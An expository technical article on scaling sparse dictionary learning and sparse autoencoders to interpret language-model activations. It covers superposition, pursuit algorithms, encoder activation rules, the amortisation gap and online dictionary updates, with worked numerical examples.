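# Scaling sparse dictionary learning for interpreting neural network activations

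## Activations, superposition and the dictionary learning problem

Sparse dictionary learning approximates each vector in a large collection as a weighted sum of a few basic vectors, called atoms. The collection might be patches of photographs or the internal states of a neural network. The method learns the atoms from the collection, and the full set of atoms is called the dictionary. Neuroscientists and signal-processing engineers developed the method in the 1990s and 2000s. Since 2023 it has been a main tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal computations. Most of the networks studied are large language models, which produce far more data, in far more dimensions, than the older algorithms could handle.

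### Activations and neurons

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each token and update it through a stack of layers. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation, written x, and its length d is the width of the model. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google that many papers use as a test case, d is 2,304.

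Each layer has two parts. An attention module moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each position separately. Both add their output to what was already there. Leaving aside a normalisation step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the activation after layer ℓ as a plain sum:

x_ℓ = x_0 + (attention output + MLP output of layer 1) + … + (attention output + MLP output of layer ℓ)

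Here x_0 is the vector the model looks up for the token. This running sum is called the residual stream. Because it is built by addition, it is reasonable to try to break it into summands.

The coordinates of the residual stream have no special role in the model's computation, even though they are the obvious summands for an activation vector. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why using word embeddings. If we multiply the embeddings by any invertible matrix and apply the inverse to the weights that read them, the coordinates change but the model behaves exactly as before. The paper counts the residual stream as another space of this kind. Inside an MLP, a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, so the individual coordinates, or neurons, do have a distinct role in the computation.

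Most neurons are hard to describe with a simple label. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) gives the example of one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic.

### Superposition

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis. A feature is a property that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". Under the hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in activation space, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its strength. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions but, as Elhage and colleagues point out, exponentially many that are almost perpendicular. According to the hypothesis, networks use these almost perpendicular directions to represent more features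 than they have dimensions. Because the directions overlap slightly, an active feature adds a small error to the readout of any feature it overlaps with. This interference stays low if features are sparse, meaning that only a few of them are active on any one token.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work out the smallest possible case of superposition. They store two independent features, each 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, in a single number h by subtracting the second from the first. The positive part of h is then read as the first feature, and the positive part of −h as the second. This readout fails only when both features are active, because h is then 0 and both look absent. The error for each feature is therefore p² and its variance is p(1 − p), so the share of variance recovered is 1 − p/(1 − p), or 99% at p = 0.01. The best linear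 readout recovers half the variance whatever p is. Using h for the first feature alone and dropping the second would give a total error of p, compared with 2p² when the two share h. At p = 0.01, these errors are 0.01 and 0.0002.

Networks learn arrangements like this through training alone. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to pass five features of unequal importance through two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

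It is less certain how far this carries over to language models. Polysemantic neurons do not prove that a model uses superposition. Shi and colleagues note that rotating two perpendicular features by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, even though the features still fit in two dimensions without loss. Barez and colleagues add that polysemantic neurons can appear in networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own, and that dictionary methods can return interpretable directions even without superposition. They still treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, which seems right. The hypothesis remains the main reason for wanting an overcomplete dictionary, one with more atoms than the d dimensions of the activation space, because principal component analysis and related methods return at most d directions.

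### The problem, and why it is hard

Suppose the hypothesis is roughly true. An observer sees the activations and wants the directions. Let D be the dictionary, a d-by-m matrix whose columns d₁ to d_m are the atoms, and let zᵢ be the code of activation xᵢ: the m coefficients, mostly zero, with which the atoms approximate it. The dictionary learning problem is to choose D and all the codes so as to

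minimise Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − D zᵢ‖², with every atom of length 1 and at most k non-zero numbers in every code.

*DB-KSVD* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) writes the same objective in the usual signal-processing form, ‖Y − DX‖², with the activations as the columns of Y and the codes as the columns of X. The condition on atom length removes an ambiguity, since doubling an atom and halving its coefficients leaves DX unchanged.

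The sparsity limit k narrows the choice of dictionary. Without it, one could replace D by DM and each code z by M⁻¹z, for any invertible matrix M, and get exactly the same reconstruction, so the data could never single out one dictionary. Rescaling the columns of DM to length 1 does not remove this ambiguity. The limit rules out most choices of M because they turn a sparse code into a dense one. Reordering the atoms and flipping their signs always remain possible, but these changes are harmless.

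The same limit makes the problem hard. Even with D known, finding the best code means choosing which k atoms to use, and with 16,384 atoms and k = 32 there are more than 10⁹⁹ choices. This subproblem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in its size. This does not by itself show that learning the dictionary is hard, but Tillmann (2014), in *On the Computational Intractability of Exact and Approximate Dictionary Learning*, proved that it is NP-hard to find the dictionary that represents given data most sparsely, and hard even to get within a large factor of the best sparsity. Razaviyayn, Tseng and Luo (2015), in *Computational Intractability of Dictionary Learning for Sparse Representation*, also proved NP-hardness, starting instead from a graph-cutting problem known to be hard. Both are worst-case results, and learning a dictionary for activations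 may be easier.

If the codes are known, finding D is close to ordinary least squares. The full problem is harder because both factors in the product Dz are unknown. Most methods therefore alternate between two steps. They first hold the dictionary fixed and look for good codes, using a pursuit algorithm that picks atoms one at a time or some other approximation. They then hold the codes fixed, or at least the positions of their non-zeros, and improve the atoms. Convergence guarantees exist for such schemes, but Valentin and colleagues observe that these guarantees need strong assumptions that typically fail in practice.

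A low error would not show that the atoms are the right ones either. One classical guarantee depends on the dictionary's coherence μ, the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms. As Valentin and colleagues state it, a code with k active atoms is unique and recoverable if k < ½(1 + 1/μ). In a dictionary with many more than d atoms, μ can be no smaller than about 1/√d. For Gemma-2-2B that is 1/48, so the guarantee holds only up to a k of about 25. Dictionaries in use often go well past this. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports averages of up to 300 active atoms per token on a larger model of undisclosed width. The condition is sufficient but far from necessary, because a single pair of similar atoms can raise μ for the whole dictionary. Codes that fail it may still be recoverable, but the theory gives practitioners little assurance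 that they are.

Valentin and colleagues cite a lower bound on the number of samples needed when the atoms must also be learned. The bound, derived for Gaussian coefficients and noise, grows with m², where m is the number of atoms, and shrinks as the signal gets stronger relative to the noise. Doubling the number of atoms therefore quadruples the minimum number of activations.

### From image patches to language models

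In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field learned sparse codes for natural images and found atoms that resembled the response patterns of cells in the primary visual cortex. Researchers in signal processing took up the idea, and in 2006 Michal Aharon and colleagues published K-SVD, which updates one atom at a time using a singular value decomposition of the error left by the others. In 2009 Julien Mairal and colleagues introduced online dictionary learning, which processes the data in small batches and stores running totals instead of the data itself. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues applied sparse coding to word vectors in 2018 to separate the senses of ambiguous words. In 2023 Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, and a team at Anthropic led by Trenton Bricken, set off the current wave of research by training sparse autoencoders on the activations of small transformer language models. In 2024 Templeton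 and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 34 million atoms on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and OpenAI trained one of 16 million on GPT-4.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the search for each code with a guess. A one-layer network, the encoder, predicts the code in a single step, and a decoder, whose weights are the dictionary, turns the code back into an activation:

encoder: z = ReLU(Wx + b)

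decoder: x̂ = Dz + c

loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

W is an m-by-d matrix, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The term ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. The sum stands in for the number of non-zero coefficients, which gradient descent cannot minimize directly because its slope is zero almost everywhere. The unit length of the atoms also matters here because, as Barez and colleagues explain, training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the atoms to match, with no gain in sparsity. Gradient descent adjusts W, b, D and c together, so SAE training is not strictly alternating. Later variants drop the penalty and keep only the k largest coefficients.

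### The size of the data

A billion tokens is an ordinary amount of text for training a dictionary. At one layer of Gemma-2-2B, with two bytes per number, it yields

1,000,000,000 × 2,304 × 2 bytes ≈ 4.6 terabytes.

Each additional layer adds the same amount of data. It fits on a few disks but not in the working memory of a single accelerator chip. A dictionary of 16,384 atoms stored at the same precision takes about 75 megabytes, roughly 61,000 times less than the data it is learned from.

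Classical K-SVD assumes that the whole dataset is available, because updating an atom requires the errors on every sample that uses it. According to Valentin and colleagues, earlier attempts to speed it up had scaled only to tens of thousands of samples with hundreds of dimensions. With billions of activations, the practical approach is to stream the data, computing or loading one batch at a time, using it to update the dictionary and then discarding it. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on each activation only once. A streaming method therefore needs a rule for what to keep from each batch, since it will not process that data again.

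### How researchers score a dictionary

Reconstruction is the easiest thing to measure, but it can mislead. In *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could give every activation its own atom, reconstruct perfectly with one active atom per token, and explain nothing. Their suite therefore also tests what the atoms stand for and what happens when they are removed or changed. The comparisons of methods repeatedly use seven measures. The first is in general use, and the other six follow Karvonen and colleagues' definitions.

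- Variance explained is 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖², where x̄ is the mean activation, so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always answering with the mean.
- Loss recovered is (H₀ − H\*) / (H₀ − H), where H is the language model's ordinary next-token prediction loss, H\* its loss with the reconstruction in place of the activation, and H₀ its loss with the activation set to zero.
- Sparse probing picks the few atoms (often just one) whose coefficients differ most between texts with and without a given concept, and measures how accurately a simple linear classifier can detect the concept from those atoms alone.
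- Automated interpretability has a language model write a description of an atom from texts that activate it, then scores how well that description predicts which other texts will.
- Absorption measures, on the task of identifying a word's first letter, how far the main atoms for a letter stay silent where they should be active while more specific atoms do their job.
- Spurious correlation removal starts from a classifier that has learned an unwanted cue along with the intended one (gender along with profession, for instance) and measures how much its accuracy on the intended one improves after the removal of a few atoms.
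- Attribute disentanglement, which Karvonen and colleagues take from an earlier benchmark called RAVEL, tests whether editing codes can change one fact about an entity and leave the others alone, such as moving Paris to Japan while its people go on speaking French.

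## Finding the code of an activation: pursuit algorithms and learned encoders

Even with the dictionary fixed, no method can try every combination of k atoms, so all methods approximate the best code. The lasso is an alternative to pursuit algorithms and the one-step encoder of an SAE, and it replaces the limit of k atoms with a penalty.

### Matching pursuit and its orthogonal variant

Matching pursuit keeps a residual r, the part of the activation that the code so far leaves unexplained. It starts with r = x and a code of zeros, and repeats four operations:

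1. Compute the inner product of r with every atom.
2. Pick the atom d_j with the largest inner product, c.
3. Add c to the coefficient z_j.
4. Subtract c·d_j from r.

It stops after k rounds. If the code may contain negative coefficients, "largest" means largest in absolute value. Because every atom has length 1, each round lowers the squared error by exactly c² and leaves a residual perpendicular to the atom just picked. The error therefore never rises, even over more rounds than the dictionary was trained for. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) contrasts this with SAEs that use a ReLU encoder, whose error levels off because they cannot add more atoms on demand.

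The method works less well when atoms overlap. Suppose d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and x = 2d₁ + d₂ = (2.6, 0.8). The inner products of x with d₁ and d₂ are 2.6 and 2.2, so the first round picks d₁ with a coefficient of 2.6, which is too large because it includes some of d₂'s contribution. The second round picks d₂ with a coefficient of 0.64. This gives the code (2.6, 0.64) instead of (2, 1) and leaves a residual of length 0.48. Later rounds would return to d₁ and correct its coefficient, but each correction uses up a round.

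Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) adds a refit after each pick, using least squares to recompute the coefficients of all the atoms chosen so far. In the example, this gives exactly (2, 1) after two rounds. Each refit leaves the residual perpendicular to every chosen atom, so the algorithm never picks the same one twice. However, OMP must solve a new and slightly larger least-squares problem in every round, for every activation. Gradient pursuit, a variant that needs less computation, replaces the full refit with a single gradient step on the chosen coefficients, using inner products that the algorithm has already computed.

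### Precomputing the inner products

Most of the work in matching pursuit goes into the first operation. With d = 2,304 and m = 16,384, computing Dᵀr takes about 38 million multiplications, and 32 rounds take 1.2 billion. Valentin and colleagues avoid nearly all of this with a method that they trace to work from 1997. Since the new residual is r − c·d_j, its inner products with the atoms are

Dᵀr_new = Dᵀr − c·(Dᵀd_j).

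The vector Dᵀd_j is column j of the matrix DᵀD, which is the same for every activation and every round. The starting values Dᵀx for a whole batch are the columns of DᵀY, where Y holds the activations. Once these two matrices are computed, each round only needs to find a maximum, look up a column and add one vector to another. The 32 rounds take about half a million multiplications per activation, on top of the initial 38 million.

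DᵀD has 268 million entries, which take up about half a gigabyte at two bytes each. Computing it takes as much arithmetic as computing the starting products for 16,384 activations, and it must be recomputed whenever the dictionary changes. For k = 32, computing DᵀD reduces the total arithmetic if each version of the dictionary encodes more than about 530 activations. Valentin and colleagues run both matrix products on a GPU when they have one, and report that encoding typically takes under a millisecond per activation. At one millisecond each, a billion activations would take 11.6 days to encode one at a time, though the work is easy to divide among processors.

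### The lasso

The lasso drops the hard limit on k and minimises

‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

over z, with D fixed. This problem is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. A standard solver alternates between two moves: it shifts z a short way down the slope of the squared error, then pulls every coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero any that would cross it.

The penalty also reduces the coefficients that remain nonzero. Suppose only one atom is available and its inner product with x is a. The best coefficient without a penalty is a, but minimising (a − z)² + λz gives z = a − λ/2, provided a is larger than λ/2. The lasso therefore underestimates the coefficient even when it has found the right atom, a bias called shrinkage. The user also sets λ rather than k, so the number of active atoms varies from one activation to the next.

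### When recovery is guaranteed

The coherence condition introduced earlier, k < ½(1 + 1/μ), comes from a worst-case comparison. Suppose x is an exact sum of k atoms and the largest coefficient has size c. The inner product of x with that coefficient's atom is at least c − (k − 1)μc, because each of the other k − 1 atoms can cancel at most μc of it. The inner product with an atom outside the sum is at most kμc. The first pick is certain to be a correct atom if

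1 − (k − 1)μ > kμ, which rearranges to k < ½(1 + 1/μ).

The residual is then a sum of the same k atoms, so the argument applies again in the next round, and OMP finds the exact code in at most k rounds. Valentin and colleagues note that the condition also guarantees recovery by L1 minimisation.

The floor of about 1/√d on the coherence, given earlier, approximates the Welch bound:

μ ≥ √((m − d) / (d(m − 1))).

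For d = 2,304, the width of Gemma-2-2B, it gives

m = 4,096: μ ≥ √(1,792 / (2,304 × 4,095)) ≈ 0.0138, so k < 36.8

m = 16,384: μ ≥ √(14,080 / (2,304 × 16,383)) ≈ 0.0193, so k < 26.4

Even the best possible dictionary therefore guarantees recovery only up to k = 36 with 4,096 atoms and k = 26 with 16,384. The limit is much lower for ordinary dictionaries. For example, the closest pair among 16,384 random directions in this space has an inner product of roughly 0.12, so recovery is guaranteed only up to k = 4.

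The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it assumes that every overlap is as large as the largest one and that they all push in the harmful direction. With k = 100 equal coefficients and overlaps of 1/48, the worst-case interference on a wrong atom is 2.1 times the size of a coefficient, but it is typically 0.2 times if the overlaps have random signs. Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements, gives a less strict condition. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) states that recovery succeeds with high probability once d exceeds a constant times k·log(m/k). For k = 100 and m = 16,384, k·log(m/k) is about 510, well below d = 2,304, although the result does not specify the constant.

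This second guarantee needs a dictionary with the restricted isometry property, which means Dz has nearly the same length as z for every sufficiently sparse z. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that checking this property directly would mean examining every combination of k atoms. Both guarantees also assume that activations are sparse sums of the atoms, with little or nothing left over.

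### Learned encoders and their activation rules

The SAE encoder, ReLU(Wx + b), is closely related to the lasso solver. Starting from z = 0 and allowing only non-negative coefficients, the solver's first step with step size η gives

z = ReLU(2ηDᵀx − ηλ).

An SAE encoder has the same form, with a trained matrix W in place of 2ηDᵀ and trained offsets in place of −ηλ. It is in effect a one-step solver whose weights are trained to make that step as good as possible. Multiplying by W takes the same 38 million multiplications as computing Dᵀx, so matching pursuit with precomputed products needs barely more arithmetic than an SAE encoder. The encoder's practical advantage is that it avoids matching pursuit's k rounds, which must run one after another.

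SAE designs differ mainly in the rule that turns the raw scores Wx + b into a sparse code. The table applies four rules to two activations, whose scores on four atoms are (5, 3, 2.5, 0.4) and (1.2, 0.9, 0.3, 0.1).

| Rule | Code of the first activation | Code of the second activation |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, with an offset of −1 | 4, 2, 1.5, 0 | 0.2, 0, 0, 0 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 5, 3, 0, 0 | 1.2, 0.9, 0, 0 |
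| BatchTopK, k = 2 on average | 5, 3, 2.5, 0 | 1.2, 0, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 1 | 5, 3, 2.5, 0 | 1.2, 0, 0, 0 |

ReLU encoders need an L1 penalty during training to make the codes sparse, and this penalty shrinks the coefficients, as in the lasso. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues measured this shrinkage on several language models in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. Reconstructions from ReLU SAEs were systematically too small, and the bias grew with λ. Rescaling the coefficients afterwards did not fully correct this, which suggests that the penalty also distorts the directions the SAE learns. Their gated encoder uses one path to select the active atoms and another to set their coefficients, and applies the penalty only to the first. It removed the bias and needed about half as many active atoms for a comparable reconstruction.

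TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty. It gives every activation the same number of atoms, however complex the activation is. BatchTopK lets this number vary by keeping the largest scores across a batch, with an average of k per activation. An activation's code then depends on what else is in the batch, so after training BatchTopK uses a fixed threshold instead.

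JumpReLU gives each atom its own learned threshold and passes any score above it unchanged. Its penalty counts the active atoms instead of summing their coefficients. Rajamanoharan and colleagues show that the gated encoder is a JumpReLU encoder when its two paths share weights.

Reconstructions made with these newer rules are still shorter than the original activations. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that reconstructions from Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, were about 10% shorter than the activations. This may not be shrinkage in the earlier sense, because a least-squares fit that leaves 19% of an activation's squared length unexplained is also 10% shorter than the activation.

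### The amortisation gap

In statistics, amortised inference means using a single trained function instead of running a separate optimisation for each data point. The amortisation gap is the difference in quality between the function's answer and the best answer. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) applies the term to SAEs and notes that the gap closes only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough to return an optimal code for every activation.

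O'Neill and colleagues proved that an encoder made of one linear map and a nonlinearity cannot recover the right code for every activation, even under conditions where compressed sensing guarantees that the code is recoverable. Their theorem covers overcomplete dictionaries and data in which two or more atoms can be active together.

A ReLU encoder cannot recover the exact code of every activation, even when only two atoms are active. Suppose it could do so for every activation of the form x = z_i d_i + z_j d_j, for all pairs of atoms and all positive coefficients. If w_i is row i of W, then w_i·x + b_i must equal z_i whatever the two coefficients are, so w_i·d_i = 1 and w_i·d_j = 0. Since this holds for all pairs, WD is the m-by-m identity matrix, which has rank m. But W has only d columns, so WD has rank at most d, which is smaller than m. The same argument applies to TopK and JumpReLU,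 because they also leave the scores they keep unchanged.

The argument holds only when two atoms are active at once. If only one is active at a time, w_i·d_j can be negative, and the ReLU sets it to zero. This is how two features share one number in the example from Shi and colleagues.

The theorem does not give the size of the gap, so O'Neill and colleagues measured it on synthetic data with 16 true features, 8 dimensions and 3 active features per sample. They scored each method by the average correlation between the true and recovered coefficients. With the true dictionary given, an MLP encoder scored nearly 10% higher than a one-layer encoder, and optimising each code individually scored highest. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding with an L1 penalty beat the SAE by more than 10% on the codes and about 10% on the dictionary. The gap between the MLP and one-layer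 encoders widened in a larger test with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions. All these data were exact sparse sums of independent features, which is the most favourable case for an iterative solver.

### Can a solver be too strong?

A better code in this sense may still be the wrong one for interpretability. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried several classical dictionary learning methods before settling on sparse autoencoders, partly to scale training to 8 billion activations and partly because they worried that iterative methods might be "too strong" and recover features that the network itself cannot access. They argued that the network is certainly not finding the sparsest code exactly, because that problem is NP-hard. An SAE encoder closely resembles a transformer's MLP layers, so its ability to read features should be similar to theirs.

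The NP-hardness argument is weaker than it seems, because matching pursuit does not solve the exact problem either, and after one matrix product it needs only k rounds that each take little compute. It matters more whether a network can do anything like subtracting one feature before it detects the next. A single MLP layer with one nonlinearity has little capacity for this, but most transformer layers are followed by many others. O'Neill and colleagues consider the restriction to one-step encoders too severe for a similar reason, because the activations themselves result from several rounds of attention and MLP computation.

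*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) treats the extra strength as an advantage. It introduces MP-SAE, which replaces the SAE's encoder with a fixed number of matching pursuit rounds and trains the dictionary through them. Each residual depends on the atoms already chosen, so later rounds can detect features that no single linear map of x would reveal. On synthetic data with parent and child features arranged in a tree, MP-SAE preserved structure that the other SAEs lost. This shows that a one-step encoder can miss real features, but because the data did not come from a network, it doesn't show whether a network could read those features. The paper's experiments on large trained models use vision and vision-language models.

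Inference-time optimisation, which researchers began trying on language-model SAEs in 2024, is a more cautious way to use a solver. They train an SAE as usual, then discard its encoder and run a solver on its dictionary. The concern about the solver's strength is weaker here because the dictionary was learned with a one-step encoder, and the solver can only choose different atoms from it.

Engels and colleagues ran gradient pursuit on Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, allowing it as many atoms per activation as the original encoder used. The unexplained variance fell by only 3 to 5%. They also split the SAE's error into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a remainder, which hardly changed. They suspect that gradient pursuit mostly corrects easy errors such as shrinkage. This suggests that the encoder accounts for little of these SAEs' error.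 The test may understate what a solver could do, though, because each dictionary was trained to work with the encoder that the solver replaced.

O'Neill and colleagues used stronger encoders from the start of training. They trained three dictionaries of 16,896 atoms on a middle layer of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model, and scored 500 atoms from each by automated interpretability. The median score was around 0.6 for both the one-layer SAE and an iterative solver, and 0.83 for an MLP encoder with one hidden layer. One would expect the opposite order if stronger encoders tended to find meaningless directions. But the researchers had not optimised the solver for this scale, could not yet explain the MLP's lead, and did not test TopK or JumpReLU. Their scores also measure how well a description predicts when an atom is active, which does not establish that the network uses the atom. The same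 caution applies to DB-KSVD, a method from Valentin and colleagues that learns its dictionary with matching pursuit and scores competitively with SAEs on most SAEBench tests.

Some 2026 work pairs a fixed solver with a dictionary trained by gradient descent. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Inference in a Flash!*, use this hybrid to compress the key-value cache, which stores the vectors that attention uses to retrieve information from earlier tokens. In their preliminary experiments, training an encoder and decoder together was sometimes unstable and gave poor reconstructions at low k. They therefore compute each code with a version of matching pursuit that never picks the same atom twice, and train only the decoder to reduce the squared reconstruction error.

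With 32,768 atoms per dictionary and 16 per vector, the cache of Llama-3.1-8B shrank fourfold. The model averaged 44.6 on LongBench, a set of long-text tasks, compared with 44.1 with the full cache. Codes from a greedy solver can therefore preserve enough of these vectors to maintain the model's performance. But compression only requires the atoms to sum to the right vector, so the experiment does not show whether the model uses the individual atoms.

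Nelson and colleagues combine the two approaches in an encoder that has learned weights but runs for five steps, each correcting the code from the previous one. They trained pairs of SAEs from different random starts and measured the agreement between their active atoms as the number active in both divided by the number active in either. On synthetic data with independently drawn atoms, increasing the steps from one to five raised agreement from 0.49 to almost 1. On activations from Pythia-160M, a small open language model, the five-step encoder reduced reconstruction error from 0.179 to 0.148, but agreement fell from 0.53 to 0.38. Sparse probing accuracy changed by no more than 0.001, and spurious correlation removal got worse.

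The paper attributes the loss of agreement to difficulties in optimisation. We would also expect roughly this result if the extra steps were fitting patterns that are not features of the network, a concern Bricken and colleagues raised. Distinguishing the two explanations would take an intervention on the model, such as removing the atoms that only the stronger encoder finds and checking whether the model's predictions change.

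## Updating the dictionary from running totals

The other half of the alternation holds the codes fixed and improves the atoms. When the data arrive as a stream, the dictionary must also fit activations that the algorithm has already discarded. *Online Dictionary Learning for Sparse Coding* (Mairal, Bach and colleagues, 2009) meets this requirement with two fixed-size matrices that summarise all the activations and codes so far. *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding* (Mairal, Bach and colleagues, 2010) adds a full convergence proof, several refinements and more experiments.

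### Why two matrices are enough

Suppose the algorithm has processed t activations, x₁ to x_t, and found the codes z₁ to z_t for them. For one activation, half the squared error expands to

½‖x − Dz‖² = ½‖x‖² − xᵀDz + ½zᵀDᵀDz.

The first term does not depend on D. The other two depend on the data only through the products xzᵀ and zzᵀ, because xᵀDz = Tr(Dᵀxzᵀ) and zᵀDᵀDz = Tr(DᵀDzzᵀ), where Tr stands for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Adding up all t activations gives

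Σᵢ ½‖xᵢ − Dzᵢ‖² = ½Tr(DᵀDA) − Tr(DᵀB) + a constant,

with A = Σᵢ zᵢzᵢᵀ and B = Σᵢ xᵢzᵢᵀ.

The right-hand side is quadratic in D, and its only coefficients are the entries of A and B. A is m-by-m, and its diagonal entry A_jj is the sum of the squared coefficients of atom j, so it measures how heavily that atom has been used. The entry A_jl measures how strongly atoms j and l occur together. B is d-by-m, and its column b_j is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its coefficient on atom j.

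A and B stay the same size however many activations the algorithm processes. The algorithm can discard x and z once it has added their products to A and B, because these matrices contain everything needed to find the best dictionary for the codes computed so far. A sparsity penalty on the codes does not affect which dictionary is best for them, because the penalty does not depend on D.

### The algorithm

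The method starts from an initial dictionary, which may simply be a random selection of data points, and sets A and B to zero. It then repeats four steps:

1. Draw an activation x.
2. Find its code z by minimising ½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁ with the current dictionary.
3. Add zzᵀ to A and xzᵀ to B.
4. Go through the atoms one by one. For each, compute u_j = (b_j − Da_j)/A_jj + d_j, where a_j is column j of A, and set the new d_j to u_j, divided by its length if that exceeds one.

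Step 2 is the lasso, with a factor of ½ that only changes the scale of λ. Mairal and colleagues solve it with LARS, an algorithm that traces the solution for every value of λ. Methods that adjust one coefficient at a time are simpler, and they are fast when atoms are only weakly correlated. But Mairal and colleagues found that the atoms of learned dictionaries are usually highly correlated, which makes these methods much slower.

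The formula in step 4 comes from setting a derivative to zero. The derivative of the summed loss with respect to atom j is Da_j − b_j. Separating d_j from the other atoms turns the condition Da_j = b_j into

A_jj d_j = b_j − Σ_{l≠j} A_lj d_l,

and the right-hand side equals b_j − Da_j + A_jj d_j. Dividing by A_jj gives u_j, the best choice for this atom while the others stay put.

The rescaling is also exact. As a function of d_j alone, the loss is ½A_jj‖d_j − u_j‖² plus a constant. It grows with the distance between d_j and u_j, so the best atom within the length limit is the one nearest to u_j. Mairal and colleagues required atoms to have length at most one, rather than exactly one, because this makes the set of allowed dictionaries convex. Convexity guarantees that repeated passes over the atoms converge to the best dictionary for the given A and B. In practice, one pass per round was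 enough because the previous dictionary was already close to the best one.

The vector b_j − Da_j equals Σᵢ zᵢⱼ(xᵢ − Dzᵢ), where zᵢⱼ is the coefficient of atom j in code i. It is the sum of the activations' reconstruction errors, each weighted by how strongly that activation uses atom j. The update moves the atom in this direction, and dividing by A_jj makes the move smaller for atoms that the data have used more.

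### One update by hand

Take two dimensions, the atoms d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0, 1), and two samples: (2, 0.4) with code (2, 0), and (1, 1.2) with code (1, 1). These codes are round numbers for easy arithmetic, not lasso solutions. The running totals are

A = [[5, 1], [1, 1]], and B with columns b₁ = (5, 2) and b₂ = (1, 1.2).

For the first atom, Da₁ = 5d₁ + d₂ = (5, 1), so b₁ − Da₁ = (0, 1). Dividing by A₁₁ = 5 and adding d₁ gives u₁ = (1, 0.2). The length of u₁ is about 1.02, and dividing u₁ by its length gives the new first atom, about (0.981, 0.196).

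The second atom's update uses the new d₁. Here Da₂ = d₁ + d₂ = (0.981, 1.196), and b₂ − Da₂ = (0.019, 0.004). Since A₂₂ = 1, this gives u₂ = (0.019, 1.004), which we shorten to about (0.019, 1.000).

The update lowers the total squared error on the two samples from 0.20 to 0.0016. Both samples are exact sums of (1, 0.2) and (0, 1), and the first atom now points exactly along (1, 0.2). The second atom tilts slightly to compensate for the shortening of the first.

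### Comparison with a stochastic gradient step

Stochastic gradient descent keeps no totals. It computes the codes of the current batch and changes the dictionary by

D ← D + δ Σ (x − Dz)zᵀ,

where the sum covers only that batch and δ is the learning rate. It then shortens any atom that is too long. Earlier data influence the result only through the present state of D.

On the two samples above, the sum has the columns (0, 1) and (0, 0.2). With δ = 0.2, the first atom becomes (0.981, 0.196), as before. With δ = 0.02 it barely moves, and with δ = 1 it becomes (0.707, 0.707), far past the right direction. The first atom's ideal step is 1/A₁₁ = 0.2 and the second's is 1/A₂₂ = 1, so no single learning rate is ideal for both. The running totals give each atom its own step size, which shrinks automatically as data accumulate.

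Mairal and colleagues relate this to second-order optimisation, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. If the codes did not depend on the dictionary and atoms could have any length, their method would reduce to

D_t = D_{t−1} + (x_t − D_{t−1}z_t)z_tᵀA_t⁻¹.

This is a stochastic gradient step with the inverse of A in place of the learning rate. Updating the atoms one at a time avoids computing that inverse but still requires storing A, which has m² entries and takes a lot of memory for dictionaries of the size used with language models.

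### Old codes and the surrogate loss

The argument for A and B depends on holding the past codes fixed, but those codes came from earlier, worse dictionaries, and a solver would choose different ones with the current dictionary. In the worked example, the sample (2, 0.4) lies along the new first atom, so a coefficient of 2.04 would reconstruct it perfectly, but the totals still contain the old coefficient of 2.

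Mairal and colleagues handle this by comparing two functions. The true loss of a dictionary on the first t activations gives each activation its best code for that dictionary:

f_t(D) = (1/t) Σᵢ min_z (½‖xᵢ − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁).

The surrogate uses the stored codes instead:

f̂_t(D) = (1/t) Σᵢ (½‖xᵢ − Dzᵢ‖² + λ‖zᵢ‖₁).

The surrogate is never smaller than the true loss, because the true loss takes the minimum over all codes, while the surrogate uses particular codes. Each update minimises the surrogate and so lowers an upper bound on the true loss. This bound is useful because it becomes tight at the dictionaries the algorithm reaches, as the convergence proof shows.

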